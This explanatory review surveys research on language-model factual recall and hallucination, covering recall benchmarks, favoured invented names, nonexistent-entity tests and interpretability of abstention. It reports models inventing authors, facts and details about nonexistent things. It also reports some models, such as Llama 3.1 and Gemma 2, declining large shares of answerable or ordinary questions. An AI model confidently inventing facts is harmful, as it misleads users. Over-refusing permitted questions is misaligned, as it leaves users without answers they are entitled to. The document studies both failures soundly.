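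Reasoning helps models recall facts, which is surprising because a question such as where Oasis first played requires no chain of deductions. Models with built-in reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. They recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored, which suggests that reasoning mostly helps to find an answer already in the weights. Reasoning also helped most where recall was weakest. With reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 79% of the unpopular facts it had stored, up from 53%, and the gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

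Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested why reasoning improves recall in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can answer with or without reasoning. They replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on an easier set. A single "Let me think." helped less. Each extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers, and the model seems to use that computation whatever the token is.

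In one example, the model was asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without reasoning, but gave the correct year, 2018, with either real reasoning or filler of the same length. On SimpleQA Verified, however, results got worse with more than about 2,000 tokens of filler.

Filler never did as well as real reasoning over repeated attempts, so the content of the reasoning matters too. When Gekhman and colleagues asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model without reasoning wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from this reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. The model again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of the same length, it named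 the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, such lists of recalled facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

The model can also invent facts while it reasons. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 attempts at each question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41% of attempts reached the right answer when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26% when at least one was false. On the easier set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Part of the gap arises because hard questions make errors more likely in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when comparing attempts at the same question.

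Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. But a system that can search the web to check those facts could usually just look up the answer.

### How much the storage test proves

WikiProfile's storage test is more lenient than its recall test, which widens the measured gap between storage and recall. A model needs to pass only one of two storage questions but all four recall questions. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six. It would count as storing 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and knowing 66% (0.9⁴), even though the recall questions were no harder for it than the storage ones. In reality, a model that gets one wording right will usually get the other right too, so the distortion must be smaller than this, though it is not negligible.

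The recall failure rate also depends on which questions are counted. A question about a person's birthday is usually direct, because biographies give the name before the date. GPT-5 failed the full recall test on 35% of the facts it had stored, but on 17% counting only the direct questions. In about half of its recall failures without reasoning, it missed only the reverse questions.

The pass mark makes less difference. When Calderon and colleagues required every graded response to be correct, instead of more than half, the strongest models still passed the storage test on nearly all the facts.

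In WikiProfile, a fact counts as stored if the model can produce the answer after reading most of the original passage, but the model might manage that by having memorized the passage word for word. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents about invented events, mixed with ordinary web text. When the invented documents made up half or more of the mixture, the models seemed to memorize the wording without learning to use the facts anywhere else. When they made up 5%, the models also got better at answering questions about the events. So some of WikiProfile's "lost keys" may be passages that a model can recite without having learned the fact in a form it could use to answer a question.

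The facts are also unusually well documented. They come from the openings of Wikipedia articles, which many other websites copy, so even the least popular fifth concern subjects with a Wikipedia article. Only about 5% of the answers to the direct questions are dates. Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other text, and the findings don't suggest that GPT-5 has stored 95% of the birthdays that appear once in a local newspaper.

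### People with little written about them

In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models what they knew about each of 4,685 people and things, many of them more obscure than this. They gave the models each name with a short description, such as a job and a field, and the models could reply "unknown". A response counted as recognition only if it included a specific, true fact that the description had not given away, so a fluent but invented biography did not count. The score, called NameRank, is the share of the 36 models that recognized the name. Fictional people scored 0.02 or less.

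| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 |
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.92 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Gold medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Authors of the DeepSeek-V3 report | 0.10 |
| Authors of the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |

Li and Shi argue that models recognize people mainly through named works. For example, the programmer Jiayi Weng scored 0.22, while his software library Tianshou scored 0.78. Citation counts explained only about a fifth of the variation in scores among working researchers. Among researchers with similar citation counts, those at MIT and Berkeley scored higher than those at UC San Diego and UC Irvine. Li and Shi attribute this difference to how much English-language text there is about each institution.

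Li and Shi also tested whether a name's presence in the training text is enough. The GPT-5 system card came out in August 2025, so a model whose training data ended earlier can't have learned its author list. Models with later data did no better, averaging 0.04 against 0.05 for the earlier ones. They conclude that a model can train on a name without learning to recognize it.

That is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. A later cutoff date doesn't prove that the system card was in a model's training text. Even a model that had learned the whole author list could have had almost nothing to add, because the list gives little about each person beyond an affiliation, which the question had already supplied.

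NameRank can't distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it fails to recall, because Li and Shi asked only one open question about each name. A model that fails to recognize a mathematician may have nothing about her in its weights, or it may have a fact that it would have recalled if asked a different question. So it is unclear how many wrong answers about people like her are due to failed recall.

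### Different failures, different remedies

If a fact is missing from the weights, reasoning can at best infer it from other facts. The model needs either training text that contains the fact, and perhaps more parameters to hold it, or a document in the prompt that states it. Kandpal and colleagues found that supplying retrieved documents made accuracy depend less on how often the training text had covered a subject. A document also helps when the model has stored the fact but can't recall it.

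Developers have cheaper ways to help a model recall facts it has stored. They can let the model reason before it answers, although this adds time and expense to every question, including the many it could have answered directly. They can also vary the training text. In experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, models learned to answer questions about an event better from news articles, blog posts and other documents than from compact lists of the same facts.

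Further training can also improve recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, and training makes the correct answers more likely. The models had to answer without reasoning, and the researchers removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, improved from 30% to 46% accuracy on real Google searches. Across three models and three sets of questions, accuracy rose by an average of about 27% of its starting value.

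To see where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before the training, then looked at the questions the model had at first got wrong. The training fixed about 52% of those where the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, but only 6% to 13% of those where it had never appeared. With 256 attempts, the untrained model could usually reach the same answers as the trained one. The training thus seems to have made answers the model could already give more likely, without adding new facts. Some of the right answers sampled before the training may have been lucky guesses, especially where there were few plausible answers.

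The method failed on SimpleQA, the hardest of the four question sets. Llama scored 5.4% before training and 4.7% after, and the other two models' scores barely changed. When a model almost never produces the right answer, the training has little to reinforce. The reward also gave no credit for abstaining, so this kind of training may teach a model to guess when it has nothing to recall.

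## Where an invented name comes from

When a model has no fact to recall but answers anyway, the question determines the type of answer, such as a person for "who" or a number for "in what year". The context then narrows the choice. For example, a question about a Norwegian chemist of the 1890s makes Norwegian names from that period more likely. Many candidates usually remain, and the choice among them depends on the model's *name prior*, its tendency to produce certain names when nothing in the prompt determines one.

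All three influences act through the same token probabilities that produce a correct answer. Zucchet and colleagues' small model likewise generated plausible city names before it had learned where anyone came from.

### Wrong authors for real papers

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 research papers, giving only the title and year. They compared each answer with the real author list and measured the error rate as the share of all names on either list that appeared on only one. For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. The prompt required a list of names and gave no option to abstain, so these rates don't show how often a chatbot would name a wrong author when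 it didn't have to name anyone.

Chinese names were about as common among the wrong names (17.3%) as among the authors in the data (16.2%). The models tended to write longer lists for papers with more authors, although the prompt didn't give the number of authors. But the lists also tended towards a typical length. For papers with a single author, the models gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong.

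A wrong name may still belong to a real researcher who had nothing to do with the paper. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes the same pattern in made-up references, where models recombine surnames from the right field into author lists that don't match any real paper.

Some of the correct names may be stored in a model's weights even when it gives wrong ones. When GPT-4o had to choose the right author list from four, it did far better than chance even on the least cited papers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the errors are failures of recall. However, a model can also pick a likely list by matching names to a topic or country. To make this harder, the researchers replaced an author in the wrong lists with a real collaborator of the paper's first author. GPT-4o's accuracy fell but stayed well above chance.

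### Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen

When a prompt gives less context, the model's choice of name depends more on its name prior. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tested nine versions of Claude, a range of GPT versions and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with sets of 30 prompts. One set asked for a single expert, for example "Invent a fictional neuroscientist for a short story." Another asked for two people, such as co-authors or laboratory partners. They ran the models at a *temperature* of 1, which leaves the token probabilities unchanged.

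Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its single-person answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%. GPT's recurring name, Elara Voss, reached 23%.

Some names also recurred together. Claude Sonnet 4 paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen in 23% of its two-person answers, and Gemini paired Aris Thorne with Lena Petrova in 37%. Elara Voss was not regularly paired with any other name. When Brzozowski and Chung asked for three people, Claude Opus 4 added Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo to Vasquez and Chen in 20% of its answers. A model can produce such groups because it computes each name from the preceding text, which includes the names it has already written.

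Two common names will sometimes appear together by coincidence. In Claude Sonnet 4's two-person answers, Elena Vasquez appeared in 60% and Marcus Chen in 30%, so about 18% would contain both if the names were independent. In fact 23% did, which is only slightly more. The evidence that the names are linked is stronger across all nine Claude versions, where the pair appeared in about 26 of 270 answers, compared with about 13 expected by coincidence. Some of that excess may arise because some prompts call for full names more than others do.

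The names became less common in later versions, though not steadily:

| Claude version | Elena Vasquez, single-person answers | Vasquez and Chen together, two-person answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 3% |

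With 30 prompts, the difference between 6% and 10% is one answer. Brzozowski and Chung believe Anthropic actively suppressed the names. That would explain the decline, but so would any change in training data that happened to favor other names.

A model can also use one name less often without its names becoming more varied. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write stories in four languages. With ordinary prompts, a model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters on average. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most common names, the top name's share fell to 8%, but the models began to repeat other names. Google's Gemma 3, for example, named 44 characters Hemlock.

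These favorites don't simply reflect how common names are among real people. In French, Leo was the top name in both the stories and the birth register, but it made up 16.6% of characters and only 0.7% of births. Post-training is one possible source. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

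### Invented authors in research repositories

The same names now appear on fabricated research papers. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for papers attributed to two supposed journals that have no entry in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. They found 1,655 fabricated records, each with a working DOI, a permanent identifier used for research papers. The records listed publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of the DOIs dated from March and April 2026.

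Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, even though the researchers had searched by journal and not by name, but her 77 papers made up only less than 5% of the records. Liam Chen, a name that the models had not favored in the tests, had 74. Some real people are called Elena Vasquez, so the name alone doesn't prove that a paper is fabricated.

By May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of these records. If search tools index them or future training data includes them, some invented names will have documents that seem to support them.

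### From fiction to factual questions

Brzozowski and Chung's prompts asked for fictional people, so a model that replied "Elena Vasquez" made no mistake. Applying the result to factual questions is an inference, but it has some basis, since the same weights produce both kinds of answer and a model that can't recall a name must produce one some other way if it is to give one.

But a factual question usually gives more context than a request for a fictional neuroscientist, and context makes the answers vary more. Even in invented text, more varied prompts seem to weaken the effect. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) counted the names a model had put into 108,579 slots in safety-training prompts, in more than 30 languages. Elena was again the most frequent first name, but it filled only 2.7% of the slots.

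The wrong authors in Zhong and colleagues' study are closer to the factual case, and they had nearly the same overall ethnic mix as real authors. The variety of names showed a weaker sign of a name prior. When the researchers counted each distinct name once, Russian names were only about 60% to 67% as common among the wrong names as among the real ones, which suggests that the models reused a smaller set of Russian names. The researchers sorted names into ethnic groups by surname alone, which is a crude method.

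So we have little reason to expect one name to appear in 66% or 93% of wrong factual answers. A familiar default such as Aris Thorne is a good reason to check an answer, but most invented names will probably look ordinary.

### What a model associates with a name

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, looked for differences in how Phi-2, Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter model, processes real and invented names. A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Tuomi ran two similar prompts, subtracted one list from the other to remove what they had in common, and converted the difference into the tokens it most favored.

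One pair of prompts began "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the" and "Ludvig von Vogelkirche, born in 1859, invented the". Phi-2 continued the first with "Tesla coil" and the second with "first practical electric motor", though Vogelkirche never existed. In a late layer, the difference between the two prompts favored tokens such as "alternating" and "electric" on Tesla's side, but only pieces of the name, such as "Vog" and "von", on Vogelkirche's. Marie Curie's name likewise favored "radio" and "Radiation", while the invented name Helena Brandström favored "Brand". Phi-2 generated the claim that Brandström discovered a new species of moth.

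Vogelkirche's name is seven tokens longer than Tesla's, which could have distorted the comparison. Tuomi therefore compared Tesla, Curie and Isaac Newton with an invented person, Halvard Kessler, using names of equal token length. The real names again produced relevant facts, while Kessler's produced name fragments and unrelated tokens.

Phi-2's uncertainty didn't always separate real names from invented ones. Tuomi measured it by *entropy*, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability. Phi-2 gave the height of Mount Cook in New Zealand as 3,724 metres. For an invented Mount Silverhorn, described as the tallest peak in the same range, it gave about 2,800 metres, with nearly the same entropy (2.36, against 2.14 for Mount Cook). Words such as "volcano" and "climbers" came up for Mount Cook, but only round numbers such as "1100" and "1200" came up for Mount Silverhorn. The prompt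 called for a mountain's height, and Phi-2 supplied a plausible number.

Tuomi chose these pairs by hand and tested them on one small model. The method detects only information that lines up with particular tokens, so it could miss something the model has stored about a name. The real names were also all famous. An obscure real inventor's name might produce only name fragments too, in which case the method would separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones rather than real from invented.

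### Questions about things that do not exist

If a person or thing doesn't exist, any specific information a model gives about it is invented, so testers don't need a gold answer (the benchmark's recorded correct answer). Bang and colleagues included two tasks about nonexistent things in HalluLens. In one, they mixed words from real names to name 8,000 nonexistent animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". In the other, language models made up 1,950 businesses, events and product brands, and the researchers used web searches to check that none existed.

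They asked 13 models from 2024 to describe each one. A *grader*, another language model that marks the responses, decided whether the model had treated the thing as real. It agreed with human judges about 95% of the time. Bang and colleagues also asked the same models short questions about real facts from Wikipedia, which helps in interpreting the results:

| Model | Treated invented species and medicines as real | Treated invented businesses, events and brands as real | Declined questions about real facts |
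|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% | 83% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 8% |

The two Llama models rarely treated invented names as real, but they also declined to answer more than half of the questions about real facts, so their low scores may come largely from a general tendency to abstain. Similarly, Google's Gemma 2 models declined to discuss any medicine, including the invented ones.

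The invented species and medicines fooled all 13 models more easily than the invented businesses, events and brands did. One reason may be that parts of a scientific name carry information. A Claude model described the nonexistent "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico. Both words came from real names, and either could have suggested the details.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built a larger test from 62,411 nonexistent terms, events, works and places. They recombined parts of real names into new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and discarded any that appeared in a text collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. They then asked whether each thing existed, what it was, and when and where it originated or took place. Any response that didn't abstain counted as a hallucination. These are the rates for five of the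 21 models on 1,200 invented events, works and places:

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |

gpt-oss-20b rarely accepted an invented thing when asked directly whether it existed, but it answered 80% of the questions about where. A question about a place or date takes for granted that the thing exists, and many models go along with that.

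A response that abstains can still contain false information. Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found false information about related things in 11 of them. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event was well documented, then described a train derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a plane.

### How well invented names stand in for obscure ones

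Jung and Gonen propose nonexistent things as a substitute for rare ones, which are hard to test in large numbers because someone has to establish the right answers. To check this, they also asked about real things that appeared at most 15 times in the text collection, and about common ones that appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, abstention rates for nonexistent things had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare things and 0.322 with those for common things.

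A model that often abstains about invented things will probably also abstain often about rare ones, though the two rates may differ. When it does answer, it may be right about a rare real festival but is always wrong about a nonexistent one. PhantomBench counts abstentions without checking whether the other answers are correct, so it can't show how many of a model's answers about rare things are invented.

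The invented names may also be easier or harder to recognize than real ones. Human raters found invented events, works and places about as plausible as rare real ones but less specific, scoring them 2.6 for specificity on a five-point scale, against 3.6 for the real ones. *Understanding Fabrication*, from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research, describes 200 invented bacterial strain names for studying the effect of plausibility, ranging from "Crimson Horizon" to the properly formed "Luminaricella splendens".

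There is even less evidence for questions about people. Jung and Gonen left out people's names to protect privacy, and neither HalluLens task asks about people. Li and Shi included fictional people, but scores were several times higher for their obscure real people, so at least some models had learned something about the real ones.

Questions about invented people can't test what a model does when it knows a person's name but not their birthday. A model could pass such a test by abstaining whenever a name is unfamiliar, yet still invent a birthday for someone like Kalai, whose name it has learned.

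## How a model comes to answer instead of abstaining

A model that can't recall a birthday can answer "I don't know" instead of inventing one. Post-trained models often do this when a name is unfamiliar. Researchers have looked for the internal signals that lead a model to answer or abstain, and have studied how training shifts the balance between the two.

### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

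Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. They had the base models complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labeled a subject "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. The model may therefore have stored facts about some "unknown" subjects but failed to recall them.

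They then examined the numbers that each layer produces at the last token of the name. These numbers mix many signals. To separate the signals, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the numbers as a sum of a few *features* chosen from a much larger set. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, and a strength, which is usually zero.

The researchers scored each feature by taking the share of unknown names that activated it and subtracting the share of known names that did. For features that detect known names, they reversed the subtraction. They chose the features with the highest minimum score across the four types of subject, so a feature that only picked out obscure films would not qualify. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated the known-name feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated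 the unknown-name feature.

To test whether these features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues *steered* the chat version of the model, which means they added a feature's direction to its internal activations as it ran. Adding the unknown-name feature made the model abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. It also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born, a question it had answered correctly before. Adding the known-name feature lowered the abstention rate slightly. In one case, the model had declined to give a birthday for Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but after steering it called him a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

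The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features also worked in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that post-training used a signal that pretraining had already produced. The signal may also affect recall. Some *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another, fetch facts about a name for the answer. Adding the unknown-name feature made these heads draw less on the name, even when the name was known.

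Asking a model whether it knows a name is a poor substitute for examining its internals. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for names it did not know.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps explain invented answers about people whose names a model has learned. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names and topics suppress this group, which allows the model to answer. When a name is unfamiliar, the group stays active and the model abstains.

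When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it had no record of him. After the researchers activated the features for familiar names, it named a seemingly random sport instead. When they weakened those features for Michael Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several familiar-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. It also declined without any intervention when asked about a less well-known researcher.

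DeepSeek-V3 could have produced its three birthdays for Kalai in the same way, although nobody has examined its features for that question. Some of the results for Haiku don't fit this account neatly. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku abstain about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the signals in ordinary use.

### Steering can overstate a feature's role

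A feature can have a large effect when researchers force it to an extreme value and still do little in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this for the two Gemma features that Ferrando and colleagues had published. They copied a feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matching question about a known one, and measured how much of the usual difference in abstention came with it:

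share transferred = (abstention rate after copying − rate before copying) / (rate for unknown names − rate for known names)

Suppose a model abstains on 60% of questions about unknown names and 10% of questions about known names. If copying the feature raises the abstention rate for known names to 15%, that 5-point increase is a tenth of the original 50-point difference.

Che and Li reproduced the original results, including the strong effect of steering. But abstention barely changed when they kept the unknown-name feature within the range it takes on natural questions, and copying either feature transferred only a small fraction of the difference. The same tests did detect an effect for a separate signal that controls refusals to follow instructions, so they can find effects at natural values.

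A single feature may be too narrow a measure of familiarity. Che and Li also tested the average difference between the model's activations for known and unknown names, without splitting it into features. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this signal into questions about known names greatly increased abstention, but removing it from questions about unknown names had little effect. In Gemma the pattern was closer to the reverse. Removing a signal may have little effect when other parts of the model carry the same information. The published features are good indicators of whether a name is familiar, but they seem to account for little of Gemma's ordinary abstention.

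*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in one model that perfectly separated fake names from real ones but lowered the probability of tokens that begin a refusal. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model put about 99% of its probability on "Nor", the beginning of the invented name.

### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, started from the other end, with the first token of the response. They collected the tokens that open replies such as "I don't know", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. They then compared the most likely token in each group:

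Δ = (score of the best answering token) − (score of the best abstaining token)

The scores are *logits*, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. If the margin Δ is positive, the best answering token is more probable than the best abstaining token. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on a question with no definite answer, which made the best answering token about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one (e^3.25 ≈ 26). The sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full response 97.6% of the time.

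They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. KUQ contains questions that have no definitive answer. SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with passages, some of which lack the answer. MuSiQue has questions that require several documents, with one of those documents removed in the unanswerable cases. None of the datasets tests obscure names. A question about Kalai's birthday has an answer, so it would be answerable by KUQ's definition even if the model had never learned the date.

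Nguyen and colleagues used *AUROC* to measure how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC averaged 0.811 across all models and datasets and ranged from 0.640 to 0.913.

The margin is therefore informative about whether a question has an answer, but it was zero or higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions, which the models tended to answer. That share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models also made the opposite error, abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions held out for testing.

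The closest result on wrong answers to answerable questions comes from Ferrando and colleagues. They found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". The feature separated the model's correct answers about films, cities and songs from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732.

### Splitting the margin into its parts

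A model's final scores come from a running total, to which each layer adds its output. The margin can therefore be split into one contribution for each component:

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

Here v₁ to v_K are the contributions of the attention heads and the *MLP sublayers*, the blocks in each layer that process every token separately. The term κ covers the starting values and any fixed offsets. If the contributions towards answering add up to 5, those towards abstaining add up to −3, and κ is 0, the margin is 2 and the model begins an answer.

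A component that makes a large contribution may not matter to the decision, since its contribution may be equally large for every question. Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave each component a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and left the model's weights unchanged. They first adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Starting from the resulting gate values, they ran the adjustment twice more, once while also pushing every gate toward 1 and once while also pushing every gate toward 0.

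If a component makes no difference, its gate follows the pressure. The researchers called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open. The two groups together form the "commit-abstain circuit", which covered a median of 5.2% of a model's components, from 2.0% in Gemma 3 12B to 11.8% in Gemma 3 4B.

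The commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier than the abstention-promoting ones. In every model, the first 60% to 70% of the layers contained more than twice as many commitment-promoting components, though the two counts were nearly equal across all the layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a push towards answering builds up first, and that a later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

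The effects of strengthening these components support this account. When the abstention-promoting components were made up to three times as strong, the models answered fewer unanswerable questions (about 20%, down from about 30%) but declined more answerable ones (about 42%, up from 32%). Strengthening the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effects, and the models almost never declined an answerable question when those components were at ten times their normal strength. The models still answered some unanswerable questions even when the abstention-promoting components were at a thousand times their normal strength.

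Removing the commitment-promoting components switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although it should have made the models abstain more. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The gating method helps explain this, because it keeps a gate open if the component pushes harder towards answering on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, whatever its overall effect. The name "commitment-promoting" is therefore misleading, since these components seem important for telling the two kinds of question apart.

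Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide when to abstain, using the contributions of the circuit's components. It was right on 81.4% of questions, 12.2 points more than the sign of the margin, and cut wrongful abstentions from 32% to 12.7%. The same kind of classifier did no better than the margin when it used random components from outside the circuit. An existing method that uses the model's full internal state averaged about 79%, so most of the useful information is available without finding the circuit. On two datasets not used in training, the classifier beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points.

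### Answering by default

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used questions closer to those that produce invented names. The 784 questions include 153 on obscure facts that probably appeared in the training text, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger). Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B never abstained on these 153, getting 51 right and 102 wrong.

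The model abstained on 147 questions, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly all such questions mention a year, and Kazei concludes that the model abstained because of this cue rather than because it was uncertain. The model would always give a name if asked about an obscure actor from the 1960s.

Kazei trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal state before the first token, whether it would abstain or give a wrong answer. To check that the classifier wasn't just relying on the question's wording, Kazei compared it with others that used only features of the question, such as its words and topic. Using the internal state improved accuracy by 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the gain was 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

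The classifier also supplies a direction for steering. Kazei pushed Qwen's internal state along it once, just before the first token, on 30 questions of each kind. The sizes of the pushes in this table are relative to the average size of the state itself:

| Response without steering | Pushed away from abstaining (1.2×) | Pushed towards abstaining (0.9×) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 10% abstained | 30% abstained |
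| Abstention | 17% abstained, 77% answered wrongly | 100% abstained |
| Correct answer | 93% still correct | 57% still correct, 30% answered wrongly |

When pushed towards abstaining on questions it had previously answered wrongly, Qwen began 97% of its responses the way it begins abstentions, typically with "As of", but in most cases it still gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its internal state, produced full abstentions about as often. When pushed the other way, it mostly gave wrong answers to questions it had declined, so it could recall the answers to few of them.

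The accounts agree that before a model writes anything, its internal state carries information about whether it will abstain, and that this information often fails to prevent a wrong answer. They differ on what the model does by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains by default, and a familiar name overrides this. Kazei found the reverse in Qwen3-1.7B, which answers unless something in the question triggers an abstention. Nguyen and colleagues describe a pattern of answering first and correcting later, which looks more like Qwen's. But the order in which components act within the layers doesn't show what the model would do without any signal, and Nguyen and colleagues used a different kind of question.

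Both defaults may be real, because developers train their models differently. Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen abstained on about a third. Kazei points to a step in Llama 3's post-training in which Meta taught the models to decline questions they had been answering confidently and wrongly. The technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma don't describe such a step.

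### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can also make a model more likely to invent answers. Researchers had long suspected that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to answer without knowing. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S, which is now several generations old. They asked the model each question 170 times with varied prompts and settings, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on question-and-answer sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

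The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did little harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all and had become worse at other questions. A linear formula fitted the results well:

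accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half of the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4 points. The measured drop was 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. The model answered every test question, so each correct answer it lost became a wrong one. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on the facts it had known best before fine-tuning was only 56%. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on types of question that were not in the fine-tuning data.

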